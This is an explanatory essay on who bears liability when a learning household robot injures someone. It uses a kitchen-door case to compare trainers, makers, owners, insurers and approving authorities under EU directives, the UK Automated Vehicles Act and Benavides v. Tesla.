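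Employers generally pay for harm that employees carelessly do at work. This is a good model for a nursing home or delivery company that uses a robot, because it profits from the robot's work and decides how fast it should go. But unlike a robot, an employee can refuse a dangerous order and can share the blame for obeying one. Bryson compares blaming a robot with blaming the private soldiers at Abu Ghraib, the American prison in Iraq where guards abused detainees. She thinks the ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command, although some of the soldiers may have been culpable too. A robot can't be culpable, so the people in charge have to take all the responsibility.

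A teacher's responsibility shrinks as the pupil grows up. A driving instructor may be responsible for a learner's mistake in the first lesson but not for a crash ten years later, because by then the former learner is responsible. A robot never becomes responsible for its own actions, so if the family's responsibility shrank as the robot gained experience, nobody would take over what they had given up.

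### A bigger share for longer training

The European Parliament (2017) took nearly the opposite view of training. In its resolution on robotics, it proposed that liability be proportional to the instructions people actually gave a robot and to the robot's autonomy. The trainer's responsibility should therefore grow with the robot's learning capability or autonomy and with the length of its training. Parliament also warned against confusing the skills people teach a robot with those that depend strictly on its ability to teach itself, and said that, at least for now, a human must be responsible rather than the robot.

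In the kitchen case, the family's share of responsibility would be large because they spent a year training a robot that could learn a great deal. Pushing through the door counts towards that share because they taught the robot to do it, but speeding up apparently doesn't, because the robot learned that by itself. Parliament left open who should be responsible for self-learned skills, but the maker is the obvious candidate because it designed how the robot learns.

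It makes sense for a trainer's share of responsibility to depend on how much the robot can learn, because a trainer can hardly make a robot dangerous if it can learn only people's names. The length of training is a much poorer guide. A year of lessons in folding towels doesn't make a collision more likely, but a teenager could teach a robot to throw knives in an afternoon. Autonomy makes even less sense as a reason to give the trainer a larger share, because the more a robot decides for itself, the less its trainer controls.

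A better measure would be how much the trainer could foresee and correct. The parents would then bear little responsibility if the robot had begun speeding up that morning, and much more if they had watched it hit the door for weeks.

To make sure that victims were paid, Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance covering everyone in the chain, with a fund for accidents that no policy covered. The visitor could then be paid before anyone settled the argument about the door. Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider limiting the liability of makers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. Limiting liability is riskier, because a company whose losses are capped has less reason to prevent a very bad accident.

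The most controversial suggestion was to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. An electronic person would have only the money people gave it, so it could do little for the visitor that a fund couldn't. Bryson told Weng that companies that use robots should be liable for whatever the robots do, and that human punishment depends on a kind of suffering nobody needs to build into a machine. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explains that the Commission didn't have to adopt any of the suggestions, but had to give reasons if it refused.

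### Can anyone separate the lessons?

Parliament's distinction between taught and self-learned skills is hard to apply, because investigators can't open the robot's software and find one file for each. They could still run experiments if the maker had kept monthly copies of the software and a record of the lessons. In simulation, they could try the robot with and without each habit. Here are some invented results for 1,000 trips with a person standing behind the door:

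| Pushes without stopping (taught) | Speeds up (self-learned) | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 20 |

Speeding up, the habit the robot taught itself, adds no injuries on its own because the robot still stops to open the door. It adds 18 when combined with the habit the children taught, so its average is 9. The children's habit adds 2 injuries if the robot doesn't speed up and 20 if it does, an average of 11. Economists call these averages Shapley values and use them to divide a joint cost. This method would assign 55% of the danger to what the children taught and 45% to what the robot taught itself.

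These percentages measure danger rather than fault. The children's lesson accounts for the larger share, although it would have been almost harmless in a robot with a sensible speed limit. A court could use the experiment to understand the accident, but it would still have to decide who should have prevented it.

The two kinds of learning can also blend. Suppose the children cheered whenever the tray arrived quickly. They would have taught the robot to aim for speed, but it would have learned by itself how to go faster. A court that followed Parliament's rule would have to decide whether the cheering counted as an instruction. Matthias points out that machines that learn while they work have no clear boundary between training and operation.

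Identifying who trained a robot is even harder when the lessons come from thousands of homes. A maker might collect recordings from 10,000 families, use them to train a new version of the software and send it to every customer. A robot might then charge at a door in a house where nobody taught it anything. A family that supplied one ten-thousandth of the recordings couldn't have foreseen this. The maker chose the recordings, decided what counted as success, tested the result and distributed it, so it should bear the trainer's share of responsibility as well as its own. Otherwise, a maker could reduce its responsibility by training its robots on customers' recordings.

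### What can the visitor claim under EU law?

The visitor can avoid most of these arguments under the EU's newest liability law. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a directive that member states must turn into national law, makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. The visitor can claim even though she didn't buy the robot, but she has to prove that it was defective and that the defect injured her. A robot is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires.

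Several provisions matter for robots that learn:

- Software counts as a product, whether it runs inside the robot or in the cloud. If a separate company supplied a defective AI model for the robot, the visitor can claim from that company as well as from the robot's maker.
- Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The directive's preamble explains that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it does.
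- Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They can't do so if it comes from software that is still under their control, and the ability to send updates is enough for control.
- If a defect and somebody else's actions together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. It may be able to recover some of the money from that other person under national law.

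The preamble's rule on unexpected behaviour is almost the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. He excused the maker because it couldn't predict what the robot would learn, but under the directive the maker is liable partly because it built a robot that could learn unpredictable things.

Under the last provision in the list, the visitor doesn't lose compensation even though the children taught the robot a bad habit. The result could be different if the robot had injured their father, because a court may reduce compensation when the victim, or someone the victim is responsible for, was at fault. The father is presumably responsible for his young children.

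The visitor also doesn't have to explain how a neural network works. Once she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the robot was defective. If the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury, though the company can contest this.

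A small part of Matthias's gap remains, because a manufacturer isn't liable if even the most advanced scientific knowledge couldn't have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Countries may remove this defence for certain types of product. The maker might argue that nobody could have discovered that the robot would learn to charge at doors. The visitor's lawyer could reply that the defect was the missing speed limit, which engineers could easily have discovered. If courts accept that reply, the defence will rarely help companies that sell robots with few limits on what they can learn.

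According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive covers only products placed on the market after that date. A robot that a family had already taught for a year by then would normally come under the previous directive, from 1985, which left it unclear what counted as a product. Because the kitchen case involves a year of teaching, it won't usually fall under the new rules until late 2027 at the earliest.

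### When does a trainer become a manufacturer?

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define which modifications are substantial. Where they don't, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or worsens an existing one. An AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification.

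The family neither sells the robot nor uses it in a business, so it doesn't become a manufacturer. A shop that retrained second-hand robots to work faster and then sold them might become one. A nursing home that retrained robots for its own corridors might too, since the directive treats a substantially modified product as new, but the definitions fit a resale better.

A modification remains within the maker's control if the maker authorised or consented to it. If a company's manual invites owners to teach the robot anything they like, the company will struggle to describe a taught habit as an outside modification. This gives it a good reason to limit what the robot can learn.

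The EU's AI Act has a similar rule about who must test and document an AI system before anyone gets hurt. A business takes over these duties from the original provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Changes that the provider planned for and assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications, so a robot that learns within those limits remains its provider's responsibility. People who use AI privately at home have no duties as users under the Act. In December 2026 the high-risk duties didn't yet apply to AI built into regulated products.

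In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault, including a user's, had caused the harm. In 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A visitor who wants to sue the parents must therefore rely on national law and will usually have to show that they were careless, for example that they knew about the door and didn't warn her.

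### The person in the car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers users who haven't trained the car. Once the relevant parts are in force, prosecutors won't be able to charge the person in the driving seat with an offence over how the car drives itself. The authorised company will answer to the regulator for the car's driving. The person stays responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts, and for the driving after taking over. If the car signals the person to take over, their protection lasts through a transition period, so a last-second handover wouldn't shift the blame to them.

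Under an earlier law, from 2018, when a self-driving car injures somebody, its insurer pays first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. If the owner had altered the software in a way the policy prohibited, the insurer still pays an injured stranger but may recover the money from the owner. This would be a good model for household robots, because the victim doesn't have to wait while the others argue about who was responsible. Owners or makers would have to insure the robots, as the European Parliament suggested in 2017.

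In the US case *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. While he was reaching for his dropped phone, the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

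The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million and held Tesla liable for a third of that, roughly $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for a total of about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury evidently accepted that more than one party could be responsible. McGee should have watched the road, but Tesla could still be at fault for the way it designed and sold a system that drivers might trust too much. Under the new EU directive, the victims could have claimed the whole $129 million from the maker of a defective car, which would then have had to seek the driver's share from him. That matters to victims when a driver has little money.

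Autopilot required constant supervision, so McGee's car wasn't an autonomous robot in the relevant sense. His 67% share of the responsibility is therefore a poor guide to how much an owner should pay when a robot works without supervision. The household robot's owners, for example, weren't expected to watch every trip it made to the kitchen.

### Does meeting the minimum excuse the maker?

A collective minimum standard would give courts something definite to compare a robot with. Under the EU directive, a court presumes a robot was defective if it breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, or if it lacked a legally required means of logging its operation. A company that left out a required event recorder would therefore find it harder to win a case about what the recorder would have shown.

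Complying with the law helps a manufacturer much less than breaking it hurts. A robot that meets every rule can still be defective, and the directive excuses the manufacturer only if complying with the law caused the defect, for example if the law required a warning horn so loud that it damaged people's hearing.

Manufacturers can reasonably complain that they may spend a great deal to satisfy a regulator, only for a court to decide years later that the robot should have been safer. A small company may not survive one such judgment. If the public has already decided how much risk is acceptable, it seems unfair for a court to decide again.

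The complaint is strongest when the legislature considered the particular danger. Suppose the law lets household robots approach doors at up to half a metre per second, after experts advised that a few frail people would still be hurt at that speed. If a robot moving at that speed injures a frail visitor, the fact that it complied with the law should count heavily in the maker's favour. But if the rules don't cover doors, nobody has decided that the risk is acceptable, and the maker should still have a reason to look for such dangers.

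A legislature could also treat punishment and compensation differently. A company that met the minimum standards and honestly reported its test results could be exempt from punitive damages but still have to pay for the broken wrist. The company would then know roughly what an accident could cost, and the visitor wouldn't have to pay for an injury the rules failed to prevent.

### What if an owner trains the robot below the minimum?

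When someone teaches a robot to break a standard, responsibility should depend on how hard that was to do. If the standard forbids a robot to learn to push people, and children can teach it to do so through ordinary play, the robot never met the standard, so the maker shouldn't be able to pass the liability to the children.

An owner who defeats a proper safeguard, for example by installing unofficial software to remove the speed limit, has chosen the danger and should bear most of the cost. The maker may still owe something if it protected the limit with a password like "1234". In the directive's example, a third party exploits a weakness in a product's security, and the manufacturer of the defective product remains fully liable to the victim.

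A fair division might look like this:

| What happened | Who pays the visitor first | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lessons made the robot charge at doors | Maker | Maker |
| The parents saw it hit the door for weeks and did nothing | Maker | Maker and parents |
| The owner removed the speed limit with unofficial software | Owner's insurer | Owner, and the maker if the limit was easy to remove |
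| A nursing home retrained it for speed against the maker's instructions | Nursing home | Nursing home, and the maker if the robot should have refused |
| An update based on thousands of homes taught it the habit | Maker | Maker |

This division gives private owners less responsibility than the 2017 resolution would, because they rarely know how a robot learns and can't test it properly. It is stricter with businesses: a nursing home, for example, chooses its robot's tasks, profits from its speed and can hire someone to check what it has learned.

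Parents who might have to pay could be tempted to hide what they taught the robot. The law should reward them for reporting a bad habit early, for example by ending their share of the liability once they have told the maker and stopped using the robot near the door.

### Should the approving authority answer too?

Pereira observes that when a driverless car runs somebody over, people ask whether the owner or the manufacturer is responsible, but somebody also had to allow the car on the road. He thinks the government must specify the tests that driverless cars have to pass. If the tests were not thorough enough, the body that approved the cars is also responsible, and the regulations must change.

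Bryson's account gives some support to this view. She considers a robot well designed only if its maker is willing to take full responsibility for it and governments are willing to license it as safe. She argues that a licence is necessary because some corporations are richer than many countries and may accept risks that citizens would rather avoid. An authority that decides which risks citizens must live with owes them an explanation when it decides badly.

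Whether the authority should also compensate victims is a harder question. If it had to compensate every victim of an approved robot but lost nothing by delaying a safe one, its officials would have a strong reason to approve as few robots as possible. People would then miss out on machines that might have prevented accidents. Taxpayers would also pay for dangers that the maker knew more about and might even have hidden.

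The authority should therefore pay only when it was careless, for example by skipping its own tests or ignoring clear warnings. Its payment shouldn't reduce what the victim can claim from the maker, or companies would gain from weak tests. For honest mistakes, the authority should have to publish what went wrong and correct the test.

In the kitchen case, suppose the authority had tested the robot only in open corridors. If the authority had already received a dozen reports of robots hitting people behind doors, the visitor would have a good claim against it as well as against the maker. If nobody had reported such an accident before, the authority should add a swing door to the test and check the robots already in people's homes.
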